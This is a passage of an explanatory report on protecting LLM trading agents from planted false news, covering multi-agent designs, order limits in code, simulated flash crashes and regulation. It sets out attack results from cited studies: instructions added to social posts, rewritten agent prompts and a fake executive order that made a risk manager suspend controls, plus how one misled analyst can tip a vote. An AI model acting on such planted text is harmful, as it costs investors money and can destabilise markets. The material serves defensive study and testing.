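Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of true and false reports, and it gives a story about Tarnbrook a 90% chance of being false, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one report in 1,000 is false in the live feed, the odds become 9 × 1/999, or a chance of about 0.9%. The model would be rejecting a story that is almost certainly true. Code can make this correction if the operator can reasonably estimate the rate of false reports, but an attacker can change that rate overnight.

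The cost of doubt also depends on how many true reports the model ignores. Let T be the share of false reports it ignores and F the share of true ones. With p, L and c as in the calculation of when to wait for confirmation, the doubt pays for itself on average when

p × T × L > (1 − p) × F × c

The fast Tarnbrook agent loses L = $2 per share when it trades on a false report and misses a profit of c = $1.50 per share when it ignores a true one. Suppose it uses a sceptical model that ignores 80% of false reports and 30% of true ones. The scepticism makes money only if more than about 22% of reports are false. If 1% are false, then out of 1,000 reports the model avoids eight bad trades, saving a total of $16 per share, but misses 297 good ones, costing about $446 per share.

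The published trading tests provide little evidence about F for any model. GPT-5.6 Luna held on two of the replayed hoaxes and usually wrote that they needed confirmation, but the test included no true reports of similar events, and Luna might have held on those too. The same limitation applies to GPT-5's refusal to act on a false arrest report and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0% under the adversarial label. A warning attached to every item might have made Claude ignore genuine news just as consistently.

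Wang and Saxena suggest letting uncertainty reduce the size of the trade, so that a serious claim from a weak source leads to a small order rather than none. They haven't tested this, and it would need probabilities that match how often such claims are false. But if the Tarnbrook agent sold 60 of its 300 shares on an unconfirmed report of a closure, it would limit the loss if the report were a hoax and avoid part of the fall if it were true.

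## Arranging several agents so that one false report does not decide the trade

An operator can also divide a decision among several model calls, so that the call that reads a false report isn't the one that decides the trade. TradingAgents and similar designs already do this, mainly to get better decisions. The protection depends heavily on how the operator connects the calls. In one test, false news changed 75% of a single agent's decisions, compared with 9% under one multi-agent arrangement and 74% under another.

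### Four ways to connect the agents

The common arrangements are:

```
Chain:       news analyst → risk reviewer → trader → order
Aggregator:  three analysts → aggregator → trader → order
Debate:      three analysts ⇄ one another → trader → order
Vote:        three analysts → count of votes → order
```

Suppose the false report about Tarnbrook's plant reaches one of these teams. In a chain, the risk reviewer may add that nobody has confirmed the closure, which makes the trader less likely to sell. But each agent also rewrites what the previous one wrote, so a summary can drop the word "reportedly" and present a rumour as fact.

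An aggregator that compares the analysts' reports can detect a conflict, such as when the news analyst reports a plant closure but the price analyst reports normal morning trading. But it can also give the most dramatic report the most weight, and if all the analysts read the same false post, their reports may agree.

When analysts debate, one with better evidence can correct the others, but a misled one also gets several chances to persuade them. If it succeeds, the trader sees three analysts in agreement. In a vote counted by ordinary code, a false report that misleads one analyst affects only one vote, however alarming the report is. Whether that vote changes the result depends on how the other analysts were already leaning.

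### A test on eight stocks

Wang and Saxena compared a chain, an aggregator and a debate with their single agent. For each of eight stocks on one trading day, they tested one text per false-news technique and ran each test five times. With five techniques, this gave 200 attacked runs per arrangement. The final trader had the same policy in every arrangement. An attack counted as successful if the action differed from the single agent's decision on genuine news.

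| False-news technique | Single agent | Chain | Aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Mood | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Selective evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Fake indicator panel | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Fake agreement | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

The chain of agents stopped most fabricated facts but only about a quarter of the selective evidence that worked on the single agent. A risk reviewer may find it easier to question a reported arrest than a list of plausible facts that leaves out the unfavourable ones.

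In both successful arrangements, the false story still appeared in at least one agent's report in every run, but the trader did not act on it. Wang and Saxena attribute this to the aggregator comparing the claim with the other reports and the real indicators, then passing on a hedged summary. They did not test this explanation by changing the aggregator's prompt.

A team that rarely trades could also score well, so the researchers rescored each arrangement against its own decisions on genuine news. The rates became 31% for the chain, 10% for the aggregator and 84% for the debate. Without an attack, the single agent traded only one of the eight stocks, so a team that held every stock regardless of the news would have scored 12.5% on the original measure and 0% on the revised one. The aggregator team did make that one trade on genuine news, so it wasn't completely passive, but one trade is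 little evidence of how it treats news in general.

### Why debate adds little

Experiments outside finance point to the same weakness in debate. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to one, two or all three agents in a debate, then asked the agents questions on common sense, general knowledge and morality. They compared each debate with a vote among three copies of the same model that had read the same material but could not communicate.

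When one of the three agents was misinformed, debate was never significantly more accurate than a vote without discussion, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. The correct agents usually outvoted the misinformed one, and discussion gave that agent a chance to persuade them. Debate raised accuracy by up to 24 points when most of the agents were misinformed. But when all three had read the false passage, their accuracy after debate was still 16 to 45 points below that of a single agent that had not read it. A trading team whose analysts all read the same feed is close to this last case.

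When the last speaker's answer became the group's decision, the group adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases if that agent spoke last, and in at most 17% if it spoke first. An operator who keeps a debate should therefore not let the analyst who reads social posts speak last.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found a similar reversal in groups that had to piece together facts. Discussion among honest agents raised the rate of correct majorities by about 11 points. When some testimony was false, discussion mainly turned undecided groups into wrong majorities, which became more common by about 16 points. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) found that agents in simulated markets converged on similar portfolios under severe stress. It attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever they are talking to.

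In Becker and colleagues' tests, one sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy under voting, with no significant loss when the passage was true. Adding an agent to list unsupported claims before the vote never improved accuracy. The warning may help a trading agent less, because the test questions had fixed answers that the models often already knew, whereas a model would not already know about a plant closure that morning.

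### Attacking one role at a time

Na and colleagues ran a longer test on Bitcoin, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla over 61 trading days from January to March 2026, giving 305 decisions per set-up. They counted an attack as successful only if it produced the action the attacker wanted, and excluded days when the agents would have chosen that action anyway.

The first attack was on a team of agents modelled on TradingAgents and running on GPT-4.1. The team's analysts report to a bullish and a bearish researcher, who debate. A trader then proposes a decision, and a risk manager makes the final one.

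| Role attacked | What the attacker did | Success when the target was "sell" | Success when the target was "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | Replaced 10% of articles with false ones | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social analyst | Added instructions to 10% of posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | Rewrote its prompt to argue for one side | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | Rewrote its prompt to reverse the analysts' advice | 18.0% | 13.8% |
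| Risk manager | Put a fake executive order before its input | 95.5% | 98.9% |

Someone who can only publish text could carry out just the first two attacks. The others require access inside the system, so the table doesn't rank the roles by weakness. The risk manager's result also reflects two factors together, since the attack bluntly instructed it to suspend risk controls and that role makes the final decision.

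Still, the other agents gave little protection once an attacker controlled the final step. Replacing 80% of the news articles raised the success rate of false buy news only to 30.6%, far below the rate from tampering with one input to the risk manager. The attack on the trader may have worked less often because an intact risk manager reviewed the proposals afterwards, although Na and colleagues did not test this separately. Operators should therefore take particular care to isolate the agent that decides last, and should not make it the only safety check.

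### How one misled analyst can win a vote

Suppose three analysts cover Tarnbrook, one each for its price, social posts and news, and the team trades only if at least two agree. An attacker plants a false takeover offer that persuades the news analyst to vote "buy". If the other two vote "hold", the team does not buy. But if the price analyst already favours buying because the shares have been rising, the news analyst's vote completes the majority and the team buys, even though the attacker misled only one analyst.

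In general, if h unaffected analysts already favour the attacker's action, m analysts are misled into it and the rule requires k votes, the attack succeeds when

h + m ≥ k

Na and colleagues saw exactly this in their second set of tests, which used three such analysts and attacked one at a time. Besides a vote, they tried a chain, a central agent that combines the reports and decides, and a revision design. In the revision design, the analysts rewrite their reports after reading one another's, and the system then averages them. These are the results for false news:

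| Model and attacker's target | Vote | Revision | Chain | Central agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, sell | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1, buy | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3, sell | 4.1% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3, buy | 43.4% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 66.7% |

With GPT-4.1, the vote was the best arrangement against false sell news and the worst against false buy news. At least one unaffected analyst already favoured buying on 44.6% of the days when an attack could succeed, which is close to the 44.2% success rate. The success rate ranged from 8% on Bitcoin to 76% on Nvidia, and rose to 68.7% overall when the attacker misled two of the three analysts.

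The 0.7% is less impressive than it looks, because the voting team chose to hold on 293 of the 305 days even without an attack. Its analysts seldom agreed on a trade, so the team rarely traded on news, whether real or planted. The figures for attacks meant to make Qwen3 buy are also uncertain, because that model already bought on most days, leaving only 45 to 106 decisions to attack.

### Choosing the number of votes

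Requiring all three votes to buy would give one misled analyst less influence. Suppose each of the other two independently favours buying on a quarter of days. Under a two-vote rule, the misled analyst decides the outcome when exactly one of the others favours buying, which happens on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of days. Under a three-vote rule, both others must favour buying, which happens on about 6% of days. The three-vote rule also makes a trade less likely when only one analyst has read a true report.

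The best rule therefore depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, express this as a ratio. With the same p, L and c as in the calculation of when to wait for confirmation, it becomes

κ = (p × L) / ((1 − p) × c)

As κ rises, the number of votes required stays the same or increases. For the fast Tarnbrook agent (L = $2, c = $1.50), an official notice with a 1% chance of being false gives κ ≈ 0.01, so one analyst's approval might be enough. An anonymous post with a 60% chance of being false gives κ = 2, which favours requiring more votes. An operator could use κ to set the number of votes required for each feed.

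Extra voters help less if they make the same mistakes. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on checking facts, mathematics, code and common misconceptions. Repeated answers from one model had a median error correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three such answers brought almost no benefit. Models from different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6. If a is the chance that one agent is right and ρ is the correlation, the error rate of an unlimited number of voters approaches

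Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this is about 14%, compared with 20% for a single agent. Independent voters would bring it to zero. Three prompts sent to the same model are therefore a poor substitute for three models, and different models reading the same false post still lack independent sources.

### Do aggregators help?

The two trading studies seem to disagree about aggregators, which combine reports in one place. This was the best arrangement in Wang and Saxena's study. In Na and colleagues' study, it had the highest attack success in seven of 12 comparisons, which covered three attacks, two models and two targets.

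Much of the disagreement disappears when the comparison covers only false news. In those four cases, the central agent was second best three times and worst once, by 0.4 points, which is well within the variation between repeated runs. Its worst results came when the attacker had rewritten the market analyst's instructions, an attack that succeeded 56% to 62% of the time with GPT-4.1. An aggregator may be able to question a strange headline, but it has less reason to distrust a well-argued report from another agent.

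The designs also differ in ways that could matter:

- **Final step:** Wang and Saxena's aggregator passes a summary to a separate trader with a strict trend-following policy. Na and colleagues' central agent makes the decision itself.
- **Models:** Wang and Saxena's reference agent uses GPT-4o-mini, while Na and colleagues used larger GPT and Qwen models for the final decision.
- **False material:** One team received a single false item in a feed that all its analysts shared. The other had 10% of one analyst's articles replaced.
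- **Scoring:** Wang and Saxena count any change of action. Na and colleagues count only changes to the attacker's target, and report buying and selling separately.

Neither study changed one of these features while keeping the rest the same, so nobody yet knows how much protection comes from the aggregator and how much from the cautious trader after it. The 9% comes from one day and eight stocks, so the rate may well differ for an operator's own team of agents, particularly for false good news.

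In both studies, most teams still did better than a single agent. In Na and colleagues' buy tests, the average success rate of the three attacks was 70.2% against one GPT-4.1 agent and between 29.1% and 48.1% against the teams. With Qwen3, it was 87.9% against one agent and between 60.1% and 82.2% against the teams. One of the three attacks rewrites an agent's instructions, which presumably leaves a single-agent system with no honest agent, so these averages may overstate how much teams help against planted text alone.

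### Damping a campaign of negative posts

A persistent campaign is a harder test for a group of agents than a single false report. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted strongly negative posts about Apple, which made up 15% to 75% of the posts a social analyst agent read. Two other analyst agents read genuine news and company fundamentals. The researchers ran the simulation, which covered November 2021, with GPT-4o-mini and then repeated the tests with a small Qwen model.

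Sua and colleagues changed the arrangement and prompts of the agents they call coordinators, which combine the analysts' reports. In one design, one coordinator looked only for bullish signals, another looked only for bearish ones, and a third agent merged their views. In another, called triangulation, three coordinators each focused on a different pair of sources, and a prompt encouraged the agent above them to reward agreement and give outliers less weight.

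| Arrangement | Shift in final forecast, GPT-4o-mini | Change in month's return, GPT-4o-mini | Change in month's return, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.15 to −1.49 | −5.2 to −6.2 points | −4.5 to −5.2 points |
| One coordinator | −0.41 to −0.64 | −0.6 to −4.4 points | −1.5 to −6.1 points |
| Two general coordinators | −0.28 to −0.50 | −0.3 to −2.4 points | −1.5 to −2.1 points |
| Bullish and bearish coordinators | −0.40 to −0.59 | −0.1 to −1.3 points | +0.4 to −0.9 points |
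| Triangulation | −0.31 to −0.41 | +0.1 to −1.1 points | +0.2 to −0.8 points |

The ranges cover the five levels of planted posts, and each level's result is an average of five runs. For the single coordinator on GPT-4o-mini, the damage jumped from 0.6 points when 15% of posts were false to 3.2 points at 30%. Posts with random sentiment did little harm.

Triangulation plausibly works because one of its three coordinators barely changed its forecast, which gave the final agent a forecast based mostly on sources that had not been attacked. That coordinator apparently held steady because it concentrated on news and fundamentals and so saw little of the planted posts. An attacker who also planted false news would weaken this protection, and Sua and colleagues tested only social posts.

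The bullish and bearish pair is harder to interpret. With GPT-4o-mini, the posts shifted its final forecast about as much as the single coordinator's, but its return fell much less. Sua and colleagues compared each arrangement with its own unattacked run but did not report the unattacked returns. A team that takes smaller positions has less to lose when its forecast is wrong. Sua and colleagues saw something similar with TradingAgents, which lost about 2 points at every level of planted posts while its returns became less volatile. They describe it as more conservative under attack.

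These results cover one stock in one month. Sua and colleagues note that the effects might be quite different in a long falling market, where constant bad news could match the fundamentals.

### True reports that only one analyst has seen

None of the three trading studies tested whether a team still acts on a report that is surprising but true. An aggregator that discounts every striking claim would score well against false news, but it would also keep the Tarnbrook shares after inspectors really had closed the plant. Wang and Saxena report a false-positive rate of about 0% for their aggregator team, but this rests on only eight decisions without planted text, seven of which were to hold.

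Psychologists have long found that groups talk more about facts that several members know than about facts that only one member knows, and *Consilience* (2026) notes that groups of language models reproduce many of the resulting failures. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) studies tasks in which the shared facts favour a wrong answer and the right one depends on facts held by single agents. Early news of a plant closure fits that description because one analyst has it and the others see nothing unusual. A prompt to give outliers less weight would lead the group to discount this news as if it were a hoax.

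The value of an aggregator depends largely on how much it reduces the response to true reports, which has not been measured. In Wang and Saxena's test, the aggregator cut the response to false reports by 66 percentage points. If it cut the response to true reports by the same amount, it would save the fast Tarnbrook agent money only when more than 43% of reports were false. If it cut the response to true reports by a tenth as much, that threshold would fall to about 7%.

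An operator can have code attach the source record to each analyst's report, which gives the aggregator a better basis for doubting a claim than how surprising it is. A closure notice on the food-safety agency's website would then count even if only one analyst had read it, and an anonymous post would not gain weight just because three analysts repeated it.

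## Limiting orders with rules outside the model

Some false reports will pass every source check and convince even a careful team of agents. In those cases, order limits restrict how much a bad decision can cost. These limits are fixed rules in the ordinary code between the model and the broker.

A limit in code still holds when planted text has deceived the model, because the code checks only the size of the order. Suppose no order may exceed 150 shares. If a false story leads the model to request 5,000, the code sends at most 150, whatever reason the model gives. The same limit might not hold if it were written in the prompt, because the model would weigh it along with everything else in its context.

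The guarantee fails if the agent has another way to reach the broker. Only the limiting code should hold the broker's access key, and the model should have no tool that can edit the limits or run programs on the same computer. The code should take prices, holdings and cash from the broker, because an attacker who can alter those figures can change what the rules allow. None of the seven published trading programs that Wang and Saxena audited enforces limits like these.

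### Six rules for one account

Suppose the Tarnbrook agent starts the day with q = 300 shares at $40 and $8,000 in cash, so its account is worth V₀ = $20,000. The model requests a change of Δ shares, which is negative for a sale. The operator could set these rules:

1. **Maximum position:** 0 ≤ q + Δ ≤ 400. The agent can't own more than 400 shares, and it can't sell short.
2. **Maximum change per decision:** |Δ| ≤ 150.
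3. **Cap for unconfirmed claims:** u + |Δ| ≤ 60, where u is the number of shares the agent has already traded that day under this cap. The rule applies whenever the context contains an unconfirmed claim about the company.
4. **Loss halt:** stop trading when V₀ − V ≥ 0.03 × V₀, where V is the account's current value. Here the halt comes at a loss of $600.
5. **Freeze:** send no orders for ten minutes if |P − P₆₀| > 3s. P is the price now, P₆₀ is the price a minute ago, and s is the standard deviation of one-minute price changes in calm trading. If s is 5 cents, a move of more than 15 cents starts the freeze.
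6. **Resuming:** after a freeze, trade again once ten minutes have passed and the price has moved by less than 2s in each of the last five. After a loss halt, wait until a person has reviewed the account.

The first three rules shrink an order to the largest size they allow, while a halt or freeze blocks it. The 3% loss level, three standard deviations and ten minutes come from Wang and Saxena's simulation. The other numbers are illustrative, and an operator would have to choose values for the account.

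The cap for unconfirmed claims counts shares over the whole day because an attacker could otherwise repeat the story and get another 60 shares sold each time. It is the weakest of the limits because it relies on a correct record of what a second source has confirmed. An attacker could also post a rumour to trigger the cap and restrict how the agent responds to genuine news. To prevent this, the code can run the agent again without the unconfirmed items and lift the cap if the decision stays the same.

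Wang and Saxena freeze trading only after a fall. A rule that also covers rises protects an agent that is about to buy on a false takeover story after the price has jumped. The condition for resuming is stricter than the one for freezing so that trading doesn't switch on and off when the price hovers around the threshold. When a freeze begins, the code should discard any waiting orders, since they were based on old prices, and later get a new decision from the model.

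Wang and Saxena recommend saving a copy of the agent's memory after a loss halt and replaying the day with clean data to find out which items misled the agent. The agent can then restart with smaller limits.

Limits on share counts are not enough for an agent that trades options, which Robinhood opened to all its US customers' agents in July 2026. In an example from Wang and Saxena, an agent sells a put option (a promise to buy shares at a set price, here $100) and buys another at $95 as protection. It collects $1 a share and can lose at most $400 per contract. If planted text persuades the agent to skip the protective option, the possible loss rises to $9,900, even though the agent's view of the stock hasn't changed. The code should calculate the maximum loss of the whole position before sending any part of the order.

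### One order under the rules

An anonymous post falsely reports that inspectors have closed Tarnbrook's plant. The share price falls from $40 to $39 over 15 minutes, with 7 cents of the drop in the last minute. The model treats the report as true and outputs an order to sell 500 shares, 200 more than the account owns.

| Rule | Calculation | Order after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum position | 300 − 500 = −200, which is below 0 | Sell 300 |
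| Maximum change | 300 is more than 150 | Sell 150 |
| Unconfirmed claim | 0 + 150 is more than 60 | Sell 60 |
| Loss halt | 300 × $39 + $8,000 = $19,700, a loss of $300 | Sell 60 |
| Freeze | 7 cents is less than 15 cents | Sell 60 |

If the price returns to $40 when the hoax is exposed, the sale will have cost the account $60. The original order would have cost $500.

But if the plant really has closed and the price drops to $36.50, selling the 440 shares that the rules held back would have been worth another $1,100 to the account. At these prices, the limits save money on average only if the report is more than 71% likely to be false. Operators should think of the limits as insurance against the worst case. An attacker who posts a new unconfirmed story every day would need five days to empty this account, which gives a person time to notice.

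### A market full of agents

These rules protect one account. Wang and Saxena also built a simulated market to see what happens when hundreds of agents read the same false headline.

The market trades one asset for an hour in steps of one second. The asset is always worth $100, so any lower price is a measurable mistake. Each second, the price P changes as follows:

new P = P + λ × [A + 80 × (100 − P)] + noise

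A is the number of shares that the agents and any large outside trader buy, minus the number they sell. The term after A represents value traders, who buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. The price impact λ is how far one share moves the price. It starts at $0.0004 and rises up to fivefold when prices have been swinging, because real markets also become thinner in a panic. The noise has a standard deviation of one cent.

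Each agent manages 300 shares for one investor and makes a decision every 240 seconds, roughly the fastest that TradingAgents could produce one in Wang and Saxena's timing tests. The agents decide at different times within each cycle. Their choices follow the probabilities measured in the earlier tests of GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These probabilities depend on the headline, the recent price change and the position's profit or loss. When an agent sells, it sells all its shares in one order, as the models usually did.

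The false headline about an SEC investigation appears ten minutes into the hour. Each agent has a 14 in 15 chance of seeing it, because 14 of the 15 designs in the review read news. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times with between 0 and 800 agents, and counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

Without agents, the headline lowers the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, only one run in 50 ends in a crash, but the share rises to 30% when there are 150 agents and to 92% when there are 200. Crash rates for the other two models are within 8 percentage points of these, and with 300 or more agents, every run crashes for all three models. In a typical run with 400 agents, nothing happens for four minutes. Then the orders arrive, and the price falls to about $91 and recovers within minutes.

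The price depends more on how fast traders sell than on how many shares they sell. If traders sell r shares a second, the price settles where the value traders buy at the same rate, which is r/80 dollars below $100. If a large outside seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price should fall by about $2.50. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%.

About 373 of the 400 agents sell 112,000 shares, slightly fewer than the outside seller, but they do it in four minutes. That is 467 shares a second, enough to lower the price by $5.80. Because the shares arrive in blocks of 300 and price impact rises with volatility, the price falls further than this, by about 9.6% on average at its lowest point.

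With 400 agents, this leaves the agents' own investors 5.2% worse off than if they had held their shares, and with 800 agents, 10.5% worse off. An attacker who sold the stock short before posting the headline would profit without breaking into any account.

The real hoaxes had similar effects. After the Emulex press release, 200 agents running any of the three models crashed the market in 92% of runs. The AP tweet and the Pentagon report crashed it in every run with 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents, but had no effect with Luna agents, which waited for confirmation.

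### Herding without a false headline

The agents can also cause a crash when no one is attacking them. DeepSeek tends to sell after a large fall if its position is losing money, and its sales lower the price for the other agents. With 300 DeepSeek agents, a 2.6% dip caused by the outside seller became a flash crash in 94% of runs. Gemini agents bought part of the dip, so it took 800 of them to reach a similar rate. Luna agents didn't trade on price changes alone and made no difference.

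A bigger outside sale, modelled on the US flash crash of May 2010, lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. When the agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the price fell by 35.9%, because they sold sooner as the price dropped. Operators therefore shouldn't expect a quicker model to replace a freeze.

### What each control achieved

Wang and Saxena then added controls to all the agents. A freeze stops new orders for ten minutes after a sharp one-minute fall. Hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and halt any agent that has lost 3% of a full position. Under a corroboration rule, an agent ignores a headline until a second source confirms it.

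The table gives the average of the deepest fall in each run with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | False headline | Outside seller | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
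| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Corroboration is the best control against the headline, but it does nothing when the agents are reacting to prices. It also has to work for nearly all the agents. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs, close to the rate for 200 agents without any controls. Adding the freeze and hard limits prevented all of those crashes.

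Hard limits respond late to false news because the agents sell on the headline before any of them has lost money. The price still fell by at least 5% in 6% of headline runs. The freeze works sooner because the first few sales move the price enough to trigger it, which stops the rest.

US exchanges already pause trading under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. In Wang and Saxena's version, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at that boundary for 15 seconds. The pause never started in 300 runs with the false headline and 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell with the price, which lowered the boundary. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still dropped 8.2%.

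### Why a halt works better than a stop-loss

Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, which sells the shares at the same 3% loss instead of halting the agent. It turned 400 of 450 shocks into price collapses of more than half.

The first automatic sales lower the price, which triggers other agents' stop-losses, and their sales trigger more. If 400 agents sold 300 shares each in the same second, the price would fall by 120,000 × $0.0004 = $48 even with the price impact of a calm market. The freeze didn't help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. A halted agent keeps its shares, so reaching its loss level adds nothing to the selling.

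The simulation probably exaggerates this cascade. Its agents seem to have bought at about the same price, so their stop-losses trigger close together, whereas real investors bought at many different prices. A single small account with a stop-loss won't move the market, but its operator could still sell during a panic and miss the recovery, as people did in the Emulex hoax.

A halt, however, leaves the account holding a stock that may keep falling. Wang and Saxena tested this with true news that lowered the asset's value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

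This is reassuring about halting many agents at once, since much of the extra loss came from the agents' own selling. It is less informative about halting one agent while everyone else can still sell. That agent could miss the chance to get out before a long decline, so a loss halt should alert a person immediately.

### The cost of false halts

A freeze sometimes stops trading when nothing is wrong. In a calm simulated hour, 400 DeepSeek agents triggered it 0.6 times on average, or about six minutes without new orders. Gemini agents triggered it 2.4 times, or about 24 minutes, because they tend to buy small dips and their own orders moved the price.

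With both the freeze and the hard limits, the Gemini agents' trading fell from 9.8% to 4.1% of their holdings per hour. Part of the drop came from the position cap, because the agents started with 300 shares, the most they could own, and so could not buy. Raising the cap to 600 shares brought trading under the hard limits back to 9.8% and changed the depth of the crashes by at most 0.1 points. An operator should therefore leave room between the agent's usual holding and its maximum.

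Loosening the freeze from three standard deviations to five reduced false halts to 0.2 per hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. The looser freeze and the hard limits together still kept every shock within 1.5 percentage points of the result without agents.

If one-minute price changes followed a normal distribution, the Tarnbrook rule would freeze the agent roughly once a day, because about one change in 370 would exceed three standard deviations in either direction and a US trading day has 390 minutes. Real prices jump more often than that, so the operator should count the false halts in past data before choosing a threshold. False halts would rarely affect an agent that trades once each morning.

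### Which results depend on the assumptions

The number of agents needed for a crash depends heavily on the market. The simulated asset behaves like a thinly traded stock. With twice as many value traders, 200 agents never crashed it after the headline. Wang and Saxena found that crashing a market five times deeper took about 1,500 agents, which they point out is only about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts.

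That comparison overstates how close a crash is. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of a single stock, so 1,500 of them hold $45 million. Robinhood's customers had a little over $250 million in agent accounts in October. The crash would need roughly 18% of that money to be in one stock, with every agent making similar decisions.

Timing also matters. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. Giving the agents a mix of five investor personalities, such as a retiree or a day trader, reduced crashes with 200 DeepSeek agents to 4% of runs, but 400 still crashed the market every time.

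The benefit of the freeze and hard limits depends less on these choices. Across 15 versions of the market, the freeze and hard limits kept every fall within 1.1 points of the result without agents. In a separate check, Luna made the decisions live in more than 10,000 calls, and the market crashed about as often as it did with the measured probabilities.

All of these tests make assumptions that favor the controls. The value traders know the asset is worth $100 and never run out of money, so the price is almost certain to recover once the agents stop selling. The tests also give every agent the controls. If only one operator adds a freeze, that agent may avoid selling near the lowest price, but the other agents can still cause the crash. A broker could apply the same freeze to all its customers' agents, since it sees their orders and positions.

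### Who the law requires to set limits

The main US rule on order limits applies to brokers. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) requires any broker that trades directly on an exchange to have controls that limit its financial risk, even when it is passing on customers' orders. Databento's *Market Access Rule* explains that these controls must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appear to be mistakes. According to a note on the legal site Mondaq, the checks must be automatic and run before the trade.

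The rule is meant to prevent collapses like that of Knight Capital, a US trading firm. In August 2012, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, its software sent out over 4 million orders within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Wang and Saxena note that this led to the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule applies to a retail customer's agent only through the broker. According to another note on Mondaq, market access means being a member of an exchange or a subscriber to another trading system, and ordinary customers are neither. The broker must also control the limits itself, so it can't meet its duty by relying on checks in the customer's code.

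These limits would do little against false news. An agent that sells 300 shares its owner already holds needs no credit, and its order doesn't look like a mistake. A broker could probably follow the rule and still pass on every order in the simulated headline crash.

The EU's rules, known as RTS 6, require more. According to Wang and Saxena's summary, algorithmic traders must check orders before sending them and have a kill switch that can cancel any or all unfilled orders. But RTS 6 applies to investment firms, so it would not normally cover a private customer who runs an agent through an ordinary brokerage account.

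Retail customers therefore have to write their own position caps and loss halts or rely on whatever their broker offers. Interactive Brokers, for instance, bans borrowing and short selling in its autonomous accounts, but this is a condition of the product that the company could change.

Regulators have discussed AI agents several times in 2026 without closing this gap. FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, published its observations in January. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) reports that FINRA identified agents acting beyond their authority as one risk. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider guardrails to restrict what agents do, but its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that the observations create no new requirements and that existing rules still apply to member firms. The observations concern firms' own use of AI, so they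 give customers no guidance on how to limit an agent.

The House Democrats who wrote to the SEC's chair in June also asked for the agency's view of agents on retail platforms. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* quotes their concern about "broker-dealer responsibilities" and the accountability of AI developers. They asked for answers by 31 July.

In two documents, the Bank of England has gone further in describing the danger to markets, but neither document limits anyone's orders. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents responding to the same triggers could amplify volatility. Breeden also said that a human could not realistically approve everything agents do and that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". The Bank is using simulations to study which features of agents cause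 herding and whether markets need kill switches that would stop trading everywhere. In its November *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England (2026) said recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) may come closest to addressing the retail question. A report it published in July recommended that it spend the next three to six months assessing the risks of AI models outside its remit that people use to manage their money. This comes from a machine-written summary, 金融界's *英央行发布半年度评估！AI暗藏金融稳定多重风险，FCA称监管陷军备竞赛* (2026), so a UK operator should check the FCA's own report before relying on the timetable.

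## Testing the defended agent

Most of the experiments so far tested one defence at a time. A working agent combines several defences that depend on one another. For example, a cap on unconfirmed claims works only if the source check has labelled the claim correctly. An operator therefore needs to attack the whole system, from the raw feed to the final order, and check that the agent still trades on true news.

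### A test procedure

An operator or an outside reviewer could follow these steps, using simulated orders throughout:

1. Freeze the model version, prompt, code and order limits, and start every run from the same saved holdings and memory.
2. Choose at least 100 stock-days (one stock on one trading day) from after the model's training cutoff, in both rising and falling markets.
3. Run the agent on genuine news, with and without its defences, and record both sets of baseline decisions.
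4. Repeat these runs to see how often decisions change by chance.
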